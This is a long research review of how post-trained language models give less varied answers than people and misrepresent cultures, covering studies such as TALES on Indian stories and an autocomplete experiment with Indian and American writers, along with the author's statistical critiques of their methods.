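*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes a model's answers less varied, using five pairs of small open models. In each pair, one model had been trained on preferences, which the paper calls alignment, and the other had not. The models played 150 people, each naming the colour they associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation".

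Each simulated person answered twice, because a model that picked colours at random would also give varied answers. If two people's answers differ no more than one person's two answers do, the variety is only noise. The diversity score measures the gap between these two kinds of variation. Human participants in the United States scored 15.82, and no model came near that. Alignment lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average.

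In a second task, Murthy and colleagues asked people and models which of two animals, or two politicians, was more like a third. They used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few of the unaligned models reached the human level, and alignment lowered the probability by about 0.08. One pair, based on Google's Gemma, was an exception: in some conditions, the aligned model was at least as varied as the unaligned one. Unlike people, the models did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

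These models had only seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger ones may behave differently. Llama-Chat was the only model aligned on human ratings, and Murthy and colleagues had to drop the model paired with it because that model gave too many invalid answers. The other aligned models had learned from preferences generated by AI systems. The results therefore show that preference training makes answers less varied, but they don't show that human raters are responsible, unless the AI raters had picked up the same tastes.

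Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by one model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, at different stages of its post-training. They scored diversity as 100 per cent minus the poems' average similarity. The score was 45.4 per cent for the original model, 20.8 per cent after training to imitate example answers, and 10.8 per cent after preference training. Each stage cut the variety by about half, and typicality bias in ratings can explain only the second cut. The effect of imitation may differ between models, as *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which imitation preserved variety and only preference training reduced it.

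Models can also repeat specific details from the example answers they were trained on. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The format of a chat may also contribute. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers separating a user's words from the model's make answers more alike, even at a high temperature.

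### Asking for several answers at once

Post-training may hide a model's variety without destroying it. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several responses with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, while a request for a range of jokes with probabilities gets a typical range, which should resemble what the model learned before post-training.

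Researchers can compare how often models name each American state with how often it occurs in a large collection of web text. When repeatedly asked to name one state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When asked to list states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to the frequencies in the text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) takes its title from the same gap between describing a distribution of answers and sampling from it.

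In poems, stories and jokes, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a direct request. When Tulu 3 had been through the stage that uses preferences, it kept about 67 per cent of the original model's variety in poems, compared with 24 per cent for a direct request. People noticed the difference as well. Thirty raters per task compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

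| Task | One text per request | List of texts | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities as well added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that a plain request for all the answers did about as well as one that also asked for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of them when asked for up to 100 answers, and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities helped a small Llama model slightly.

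Rewording a request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea then appeared in about 35 per cent of the answers that expressed a classifiable idea, down from 48 per cent. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good. Zhang and colleagues used another model to judge quality and found that it stayed about the same for poems overall, but fell somewhat for smaller models.

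Verbalized sampling seems never to have been tested on cultural content. Zhang and colleagues used it for creative writing, simulated conversations about a charity donation, lists of facts and maths problems. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about everyday customs and values, but the closest method it included to verbalized sampling was an instruction to give novel answers. Even if verbalized sampling worked perfectly, it would only restore the proportions the model learned from its training documents. The answers would still rarely mention a village custom that almost nobody has written about, and they would still mostly repeat an outsider's account if that account dominates the documents.

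### Changing the model itself

A special prompt helps only the people who know about it. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue that training should also preserve variety by default, though they did not test a way to do so. Based on the formulas above, a developer could estimate the typicality bonus and subtract it from the reward, or add a bonus for answers that differ from other answers to the same request.

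*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reverses part of post-training. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the method returns some of them to their state before post-training. On open questions with many correct answers, the repaired models gave more varied answers than the ordinary post-trained ones in all three model families tested, and the answers remained mostly correct. The repaired models' answers were still more varied when verbalized sampling was added, so the two methods can work together. The repair requires access to the model's internal values, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

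### The same arguments in public debate

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's, which *Artificial Hivemind* does not. It uses 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times*, in which invited writers answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote essays on the same questions. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped. It agreed with human checkers 93 per cent of the time on whether two arguments were substantially the same.

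In the study, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. In the cleanliness debate, all five models argued that Americans should keep up basic hygiene but give up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers agreed. One of the others wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures and lead to misunderstandings, and another wrote that religious purification is a search for the sacred. None of the models' standard answers made either point.

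Two features of the design widen the gap between people and models. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument, which hides any variety among the rest. Newspaper editors also presumably invite writers they expect to disagree, so ordinary people might repeat each other more than these writers do. Training on the old debates is a less likely explanation for the gap. The study also used forums from the *Boston Review*, and some of the models could not have seen the six most recent in training. In those six, 84.0 per cent of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models'.

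Models from 2026 can still give similar answers, even though the claims in model answers have become more varied since 2022. A long essay can contain many new facts and still reach the usual conclusion. The two findings are compatible because Wright and colleagues counted every claim in answers to 200 differently worded requests, while Kim and colleagues compared the main points of answers to one question.

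When Kim and colleagues asked models for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to 45 per cent for GPT-5.5 and to 82 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than among the human writers. But each model covered only about half of the arguments that people had made, and many of the arguments it added appeared in none of the human essays. Asking for variety works least well for unusual views, since all five models together found 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made but 67.8 per cent of those that only one person had made.

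Giving a model a person's point of view also failed to make its reasons as varied as people's. In one condition, the models received a writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and had to generate the supporting reasons. When the same model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4 per cent of its reasons were unique, compared with 41.0 per cent of the human writers' reasons.

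Kim and colleagues also tested two reward models trained on human preferences. The models scored human essays with a common argument higher than those with a unique one in 74.7 and 67.0 per cent of debates. This is consistent with typicality bias, but common arguments may also be common because they are good. A judge instructed to score only the quality of the argument also favoured the common ones, in 62.0 per cent of debates. Either way, training a model on such scores will push it further toward the arguments that most people already make.

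## Errors and stereotypes in model-written stories and descriptions

Similar answers can still describe people accurately. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this for India by giving people model-written stories set in their home regions. Stories are a demanding test because they need details such as what the characters eat, wear and call each other.

The study began on a small scale so that Indian readers would define what counted as a misrepresentation. Nine people discussed stories in three focus groups, and another 15 marked up stories individually. GPT-4 wrote the stories in English from simple requests, such as one for a story about the childhood of a person from Chennai. The researchers sorted the readers' comments into seven kinds:

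| Kind | In the story | Reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya, a traditional ornament | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | A whole city would not celebrate one person's wedding |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people there prefer tea |
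| Oversimplification | A meal includes "Kolkata fish curry" | The city has many fish dishes, each with its own name |
| Factual error | A character visits a named market in Guntur | The market does not exist |
| Linguistic error | A woman's aunt is called "Phuphaji" | The word means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas | A priest with that name would be at a church |

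The 24 readers came from one academic institution and averaged about 24 years old, so older or rural readers might have identified other kinds of problems.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar list from a study in Africa, in which 19 members of five communities judged 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. One story described umxhentso, a Xhosa dance, as a food. Sadza, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in stories about three communities outside Zimbabwe. The list also includes omission, where a story contains no errors but could be about anyone. A Xhosa reader called one example "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Omission is hard to record in a study like *TALES*, where readers mark problems by highlighting sentences.

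### How often readers found a problem

For the main part of *TALES*, six models wrote 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages, each about 1,000 words long. The 108 readers came from 71 places, and each read five stories set in a place they knew well. They highlighted 2,925 passages, or 5.42 per story, and found at least one problem in 88 per cent of the stories.

The 88 per cent figure counts every story with at least one mark, and readers were asked to mark clichés, spelling mistakes and anything that seemed odd, so it doesn't show how many stories contained a false statement. The study also had no stories by human writers for comparison. A novelist from Delhi writing about a small town in Manipur might collect several marks too. Some of the requests may have encouraged clichés, such as one for a story about a tourist who learns a family's unfamiliar traditions.

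Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 per cent more marked problems than stories in English. Stories in nine languages with less text available for training, including Telugu and Marathi, had about four times as many. Most of the extra problems were bad grammar, spelling or word choice. But cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to those stories having fewer cultural details, such as named dishes, garments and rituals.

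Stories set in towns of fewer than 100,000 people had about one more mark than stories set in cities of over a million. Cultural and factual errors increased the most, which is what one would expect if less has been written about small towns. Aya, a model designed for many languages and cultures, was the only one of the six that did not show this pattern. It also had the most marks overall:

| Model | Marks per story | Cultural details per story | Share of details misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
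|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama's stories had the fewest marked errors, but they contained about half as many cultural details as Gemini's, and nearly twice the share of those details were wrong. Ranking the models by error count alone would therefore put the one with the blandest stories first. Errors were also only weakly correlated with how relatable readers found a story (−0.27). All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

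### Knowing a fact and using it

One story included pakhala, a fermented rice dish, on the menu at a wedding feast in Odisha, although hosts there do not usually serve it at weddings. The model may have lacked this knowledge, or it may have failed to use it while writing. To distinguish between these explanations, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions that make sense without the story. The pakhala passage became a question about which of three dishes is typically not served at wedding feasts. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions from the readers' comments, and 61 people checked them.

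The six models answered an average of 76.9 per cent of the English questions correctly, and 59.8 per cent of those in Indian languages. The results were similar when each model answered only the questions based on its own stories, with scores ranging from 71.2 per cent (Qwen) to 86.7 per cent (Llama) in English and from 36.5 per cent (Aya) to 72.2 per cent (Gemini) in Indian languages. In English, the models could therefore usually answer correctly about something they had got wrong in a story.

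Some of these answers were probably guesses. About 43 per cent of the English questions were multiple choice or true/false. If the multiple-choice questions had three options each, random guessing would score about 17 per cent overall. Correcting for guessing lowers the English average only to about 72 per cent. A bigger problem is that a question points to the relevant fact. For example, asking which dish does not belong at a wedding reveals that one of them doesn't. Some questions also tested something other than factual knowledge, such as the ability to tell which of two sentences contained a cliché.

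Question format can greatly affect how well a model scores. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 59 questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria, first as multiple choice and then as open questions. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time, but only 2.3 per cent of its open answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2 and 26.0 per cent. Some wrong options were easy to reject without knowing Igbo culture. For a proverb about sharing within the family, one option was to give equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". However, a single native speaker graded all the open answers, and explaining a custom is harder than naming it. More than half of the *TALES* questions asked for a one-word answer, which is harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer but doesn't require an explanation.

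Changing how a model works through a task gives better evidence that it has knowledge it doesn't use. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that chose the right meaning of a cultural term in a quiz but mistranslated it in a sentence. Several models translated better when told to list and explain the cultural terms in each sentence first, although nobody had given them new information. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) likewise found that models could work out a user's background but did not adapt their answers to it unless guided to reason about it. According to *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B often recognised a taboo in a test but failed to respect it in practice.

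The two causes need different remedies. If a fact is missing, a developer can add documents about it to the training data or use retrieval. If the model has learned the fact but doesn't use it, more documents may not help, but a planning or checking step might. For example, an application could have the model list who wears what at a wedding in Maharashtra before it writes the story. Users can ask for such a list themselves only if they suspect that there are rules about dress. Bhagat and colleagues did not test any remedy. Their results suggest that a checking step would help most in English, and that missing facts are a larger part of the problem in the smaller Indian languages. Neither remedy would remove clichés, because they can be accurate, as with the popularity of filter coffee in South India.

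### What residents and models emphasise

An accurate description can still emphasise things that matter little to the people it describes. *Cultural Authenticity* compares what models emphasise with what people value, using a survey in nine countries, including Brazil, India, Italy and Japan. The survey asked residents which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their own culture. A language model sorted their answers into 11 topics, and a manual check of 258 answers found the labels 97 per cent accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku then each gave 425 answers about each country's culture. Gemini 2.5 Pro also labelled the topics in all the models' answers, including its own.

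Buildings and other physical places made up 45 per cent of the residents' mentions on average, and customs 14 per cent. No other topic exceeded 8 per cent. The models' mentions were spread much more evenly across topics. An even split would give each topic about 9 per cent, far below the residents' share for buildings but well above their shares for religious rituals (3.4 per cent) and fashion (1.5 per cent).

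*Cultural Authenticity* compares this pattern to the "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for how visitors focus on what is exotic and miss ordinary life. The survey supports the comparison only in part. Residents also often named temples and monuments, which tourists visit, and values and beliefs made up less than 7 per cent of their mentions. The word "artifacts" in the question may have led them to name physical things. The models also had different tasks, including trip planning and content writing, and their long answers had room for many topics. The models' descriptions therefore seem closer to an encyclopedia entry than to a tourist's view.

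Comments from Indian readers in *TALES* are better evidence that models write about a culture as a tourist would. In one story, pupils in Rajasthan wore festival clothes to school. In another, set in Kerala, a character belonged to the school's Kathakali group, although this dance is too specialised to be a casual school activity. One reader concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India." Autocomplete suggestions can also exoticise Indian food.

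### What the 0.97 correlation shows

*Cultural Authenticity* also examines whether different models misjudge the same topics. For each topic and country, it defines a model's error as the model's share of mentions minus the residents' share. These errors had a correlation of 0.971 between Gemini and GPT-4o, 0.977 between Gemini and Claude, and 0.968 between Claude and GPT-4o. The paper concludes that the models share a bias from their training and that switching between them would hardly help.

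However, the method makes a high correlation likely, because each model's error includes the same residents' figures. Let h be the residents' shares, and m₁ and m₂ the shares of two models. Suppose that the models' shares are unrelated to each other and to h, and that both vary by the same amount, Var(m), across topics. Then

corr(m₁ − h, m₂ − h) = Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(m))

The residents' average shares have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, mainly because residents mentioned buildings so often. If each model's shares are nearly even, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 144 / (144 + 4), or 0.97. Two models could therefore produce the published result even if their shares had nothing in common except being nearly even.

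The correlation shows that all three models depart from residents' priorities in much the same way, so someone who switches between them will probably get a similar balance of topics. The models may still make different factual mistakes. For instance, two models might both mention food while only one names the right dishes. The correlation also does not establish that shared training data caused the pattern.

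Gemini's emphasis was closest to residents' in six countries, and GPT-4o's in the other three. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents less well in countries culturally further from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend. In *TALES*, Aya's stories had twice as many marks as Gemini's. Changing models may therefore greatly reduce the errors in a story, even if the new model covers the same topics.

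### Models that play members of a group

Wang and colleagues argue that training text that names a group often describes it from an outsider's perspective. To test whether this affects models' answers, they surveyed 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves, and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. Four models then each answered as a member 100 times. If the models had mainly learned how members describe themselves, their answers should be closer to the members' answers than to the non-members' imitations.

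In one question, the researchers asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. They measured similarity in six ways for each of the four models, which made 24 comparisons per identity. Answers from models playing a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The pattern was less consistent for other identities. The pattern disappeared when models judged whether a message was offensive, a task where identity made little difference to the answers.

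The result for White people fits the argument because White Americans seldom mention their own race, so text that does mention it may often come from other people. Wang and colleagues did not examine the training data, but they tested a related prediction. People's names often appear beside text they wrote, whereas labels such as "a Black man" usually don't, so a name should bring a model closer to how members of the group write. When the researchers replaced the label with a name such as Darnell Pierre, answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of group members. Names made less difference for White men and women.

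The models also made members of the same group seem too alike. When the researchers sorted answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. Models playing non-binary people often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same experience, though one participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve the problem, because its answers became nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

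These models date from 2023, two of them were small, and the study covered only American identity groups. Newer models may portray members of these groups better. But in their 2026 essay experiment, Kim and colleagues also found that models gave less varied reasons than people did, even when assigned a person's point of view.

### When members of a culture disagree

Members of a culture often disagree about what is authentic, so one reader may call a custom an error when another reader's family follows it. Some South Indian communities perform Kashi Yatra, in which the groom pretends to renounce the world, but a reader in *TALES* objected to a wedding that included it because it "is not a ritual in our culture".

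Only one person read each story in the main part of *TALES*, so nobody knows how many of the 2,925 marks a second reader would have confirmed. Bhagat and colleagues also chose not to calculate agreement when they drew up the seven kinds, because they expected judgements to depend on personal experience. They settled differences through discussion within the research team. They did measure agreement on the question bank, where two checkers agreed 85.2 per cent of the time on whether a question was valid, 82.2 per cent on whether its answer was correct, and 68.5 per cent on whether it had only one possible answer. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If two checkers each said yes to a random 80 per cent of questions, they would agree on 68 per cent.

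In the African study, several members of each community scored the same stories from 0 to 100. Ochieng and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between stories rather than between raters. The correlation was 0.81 for the Hausa, 0.60 to 0.63 for the Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa, and 0.33 for the Xichangana community in Mozambique.

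The figure for Xichangana is low because the raters gave nearly all the stories low scores, with an average of 24.5, so even small differences between raters made up much of the variation. It does not mean that they disagreed about whether the stories were good. One complaint was that the stories' Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Language models used as judges scored the same stories 35 to 45 points higher, so they can't simply replace community members.

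Ochieng and colleagues then held group discussions about the stories that raters had disagreed on. The raters explained their reasons and could change their minds. Their explanations make the disagreements easier to interpret, but 19 people are too few to show how opinions differ by age, class or religion.

Other studies use methods that can hide disagreement. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed questions on which Igbo speakers could not agree, which gives a more reliable answer key but excludes contested customs. *Cultural Authenticity* averages the answers from each country, so a deep split between two groups can look like moderate interest among everyone. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) scores models by how closely they match the majority's pattern of answers, so a model could do well by ignoring every minority view. The paper warns that a high score does not mean better cultural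 knowledge.

Researchers can also treat disagreement as information. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of generated images, kept each person's written reasons as well as their scores. The reasons showed that two people sometimes noticed different problems in an image, or judged the same problem differently. Wang and colleagues go further and treat the variety among a group's members as something a model should reproduce.

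Disagreement between readers matters more for some errors than for others. One knowledgeable reader can catch mistakes that few people would dispute, such as making Father Thomas a temple priest or describing a dance as a food. Whether filter coffee is a cliché is more debatable, so that judgement needs several readers. The 88 per cent figure in *TALES* combines both kinds of error. The average of 0.8 cultural inaccuracies per English story is a more cautious estimate of how often models get a culture wrong, although it still depends on one reader's judgement of each story.

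## Indian and American writers using autocomplete

When a model writes a whole story, its mistakes reach the reader unless someone edits them out. Autocomplete lets the writer reject suggestions every few words, so people who know their own culture might keep out most of the mistakes and clichés. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 118 people, 60 from India and 58 from the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Each had lived in the same country since birth.

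The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them. Each participant wrote four English texts of at least 50 words each, for a total of 472 texts.

Whenever a writer in the first two groups paused for a tenth of a second, the software requested a suggestion of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The suggestion appeared in grey, as in Gmail, after about half a second. The writer could press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it. After accepting a suggestion, the writer had to type at least one character before the next one appeared, so nobody could finish an essay by pressing Tab repeatedly.

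### Four tasks for four layers of culture

The tasks follow a model by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared culture to an onion. An outsider can observe the outer layers, but the values at the core are so familiar that even members of the culture may not notice them.

| Layer | What it contains | Task | Phrases GPT-4o often suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Words and objects with a shared meaning, such as food or clothes | Favourite food, and why | "food is pizza", "is sushi because" |
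| Heroes | Real or fictional people whom the culture admires | Favourite celebrity or public figure, and why | "because of his", "known for his" |
| Rituals | Shared activities, such as festivals and greetings | Favourite festival or holiday, and how the writer celebrates it | "festival is christmas", "family and friends" |
| Values | Preferences for how things should be | An email asking the boss for two weeks' leave, with the reason | "finds you well", "request a two-week" |

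Suggestions that changed only which foods and festivals people named would affect only the outer layers of culture. The email task was meant to detect deeper changes, since it doesn't call for a dish or holiday and the writer has to decide how to address a superior. It is a rough test of values, however, because Indians and Americans may also differ in their reasons for taking leave, which is a difference in content rather than values. A separate questionnaire did confirm that the two nationalities differed on eight of ten values, including power, tradition and conformity.

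The Indian participants were mostly men, and 85 per cent had a degree. People who work on an English-language research site probably also know American culture better than most Indians do, which would make the two groups' writing more alike from the start.

### How much of the model's text people kept

The average AI reliance score was 0.53 for Indians and 0.42 for Americans, but the scores overlapped a lot. If an assisted text is picked at random from each country, the Indian one has the higher score about 64 per cent of the time. Indians also accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, on average 25 per cent per text compared with 19 per cent for Americans.

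Across all texts, writers accepted 12.3 per cent of 12,015 suggestions. This is lower than both averages because people who type a lot see many suggestions and accept few, so they have more influence on the total. Of the rejected suggestions, 68.8 per cent disappeared within half a second, probably before the writer had read them. Excluding those, the acceptance rate is about 31 per cent. The overall rate rose from 9.2 per cent in the first third of a text to 15.9 per cent in the last, perhaps because the model had more text to work from.

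Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found the gap between the countries again in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, which reused the design to test a warning about the model's values. Average reliance was 0.44 among Indians and 0.18 among Americans. Agarwal's team suggests that Indians rely more on autocomplete because it is more useful to people writing in a second language and because trust in AI is higher outside the West. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

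Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, which would mean the suggestions suited them less. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 per cent of their texts, and Americans in 59.4 per cent. To test this difference, the researchers drew 100 random samples from each country's texts, calculated the percentage in each sample, and ran a t-test on the two sets of percentages. The evidence for a difference appeared very strong (t = 6.48).

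But all the samples came from the same 260 texts, so drawing more of them adds no information about people. It does raise t. With k samples per country, a difference of 4.1 points, and standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.8 points between samples,

t ≈ 4.1 / √((4.2² + 4.8²) / k) ≈ 0.64 √k

Ten samples from the same essays would give a t of about 2, and 10,000 would give about 64. A direct comparison of the 144 Indian and 116 American texts gives a difference of 4.1 points with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 6 points, which is no evidence of a difference. Even a real gap would not show that the suggestions fitted Indians badly, because people who accept more suggestions have more chances to change one. Gao and colleagues found similar modification rates in the two countries.

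### Did Americans benefit more?

Both Indians and Americans wrote faster with suggestions. Indians writing alone averaged 278 seconds per text, while those with suggestions averaged 180 seconds, a reduction of 35 per cent. For Americans, the averages were 232 and 161 seconds, a reduction of 30 per cent. The difference between the two groups' time savings was not statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more, because Indians benefited less from each suggestion. They divided each writer's speed, in words per second, by the number of suggestions the writer accepted, leaving out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions. Indians scored clearly lower on this measure.

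The trouble is that the measure counts all of a writer's speed, including the speed he or she would have had anyway. Suppose someone writes b words per second unaided and each accepted suggestion adds g. After k suggestions, the score is

(b + gk) / k = b/k + g

This score falls as k, the number of accepted suggestions, rises, even though every suggestion adds the same amount. If b is 0.25 and g is 0.02, a writer who accepts two suggestions scores 0.145 and one who accepts five scores 0.07. Since Indians accepted more suggestions, they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion helped them as much as it helped Americans. Leaving out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions doesn't fix this, because the score falls fastest when k is low. A fairer measure would first subtract the speed of people writing without autocomplete.

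Indian writers kept more of the model's words than American writers did and saved about as much time. They may still have benefited less if their text lost something by including those extra words.

### Similarity between the two countries

The researchers paired every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. The average was 0.48 when people wrote alone and 0.54 when they had autocomplete suggestions.

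The statistical test treats these scores as independent observations. It isn't valid as it stands, because the 2,784 scores without suggestions come from only 53 people and the 4,176 scores with suggestions come from only 65. Each Indian essay appears in 29 of the pairs, so one person with an unusual favourite food lowers 29 scores.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in scores comes from differences between Indian essays, a quarter from differences between American essays, and half from the particular pairing. If there are n Indians and m Americans, and a person's four texts count as independent, the standard error of an average score is about

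(σ/2) × √(0.25/n + 0.25/m + 0.5/(nm))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, 0.11 without suggestions and 0.13 with them. The standard error of the rise is then about 0.011, more than three times what the published test implies. The rise of 0.06 is still about five times this larger standard error. The true ratio is smaller, because the shares are guesses and a person's four texts are not really independent, but the rise probably isn't due to chance.

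Agarwal's team used only one embedding model, and another might give a different result. Liu and Shu checked this for a similar randomised experiment, in which Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers an AI-generated idea. They re-encoded the 293 stories with three embedding models, and under each model the assisted stories were more alike than the unassisted ones.

### Which way the writing moved

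Agarwal and colleagues tested which group's writing had moved toward the other's by comparing Indians who had suggestions with Americans who wrote alone, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who wrote alone. In both comparisons, the two groups' writing was more similar than when neither group had suggestions. The effect size (the increase in similarity divided by the standard deviation) was 0.22 when only the Indians had suggestions and 0.12 when only the Americans did. The researchers take this as a sign that the model moves Indian writing toward American writing more than the reverse.

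They did not test whether the gap between the effects of 0.22 and 0.12 is larger than chance would produce. With a standard deviation of about 0.12, these effects correspond to rises of roughly 0.026 and 0.014. The difference between the rises is 0.012, with a standard error of about 0.011 under the assumptions used above. The data are therefore good evidence that convergence occurred, but only weak evidence of its direction.

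Indians also kept more of the suggested text than Americans did, which would change their essays more whatever the text's cultural slant. Agarwal's team argues that this higher reliance is part of the finding, not a flaw to correct for. That seems right when asking how such a tool affects Indian writing, but less satisfactory when asking whether the suggestions themselves are Western, since the difference in reliance could produce part of the result.

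The experiment also compares GPT-4o's suggestions only with no suggestions, not with suggestions designed for India. Any autocomplete might make people write more alike. Similarity rose among both Indians and Americans, by statistically indistinguishable amounts, even though a Western model should change Americans' writing least. A third condition, with a model told that the writer is Indian, could have separated the effect of Western suggestions from the effect of having any suggestions.

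### Telling the authors apart

The researchers also ran a test that did not rely on average similarity. They trained a program called a classifier to guess from an essay's embedding whether its author was Indian or American, repeatedly training it on most of the essays and testing it on the rest. Its accuracy was 90.6 per cent for essays written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent for essays written with them, so the error rate rose from about one in 11 to one in six.

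On the emails alone, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 82.9 per cent without suggestions to 60 per cent with them. That is only slightly better than the 55 per cent it would have scored by labelling every assisted email "Indian", since Indians wrote 36 of the 65. The published test compares accuracy across rounds of training that share most of their data, which again makes the result look more certain than it is. But the drop is still nearly three times its standard error if we count individual emails. The classifier was right on about 44 of 53 emails written without suggestions and 39 of 65 written with them.

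This is the best evidence that suggestions change more than the choice of dishes and festivals. The researchers also make a weaker argument. They reran the classifier on small random selections of the 3,072 numbers in each embedding, and it still did worse on assisted essays. They reason that so few numbers could hardly represent a particular food or celebrity. But an embedding spreads information about content over many of its numbers, so a random selection can still contain much of it.

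The classifier also can't show which group's writing moved toward the other's. It would do just as badly if both Indians and Americans had adopted the model's standard email, which hopes the message finds the boss well. Losing some of these differences may not bother anyone. Agarwal and colleagues are more worried about workplaces with a strict hierarchy, where an email that sounds too direct or informal could offend a superior.

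### Was it only better grammar?

Most of the Indian participants were presumably writing in a second language, so the model might have made their essays more American simply by correcting their English. The researchers tested this by running all the essays through LanguageTool, a program with more than 6,000 grammar rules. They turned off its spelling rules because it marked Indian names as mistakes. In both countries, essays written with suggestions had fewer errors, but the difference was statistically significant only for the Americans. If grammar correction explained the convergence, one would expect a larger reduction in errors among the Indians.

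That makes grammar unlikely to explain all of it. But a rule checker does not measure how idiomatic a sentence is. One of the unassisted Diwali essays includes "We lighten our houses with earthen lamps", which may break no rule, but an American would write "light". Ten-word suggestions in fluent standard English could remove many such phrases without lowering the error count.

The suggestions also changed the Indian writers' vocabulary. The researchers divided the number of different words in each text by its total number of words. Indians writing alone had a lower ratio than Americans writing alone, but with suggestions the difference disappeared. Individual Indian essays used a wider range of words, even as the essays became more alike as a group. Whether the wider vocabulary counts as Westernisation or as help with English depends partly on what the writers wanted, which the researchers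 did not ask.

### Diwali, biryani and other examples

Agarwal and colleagues also read the Indian essays and compared pairs on the same subject to see what a reader would miss, which numbers of this kind don't show. In the unassisted Diwali essay, the writer worships Lakshmi, sets off firecrackers and eats sweets for at least four days. The essay written with autocomplete describes a "traditional Indian breakfast", new clothes, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth".

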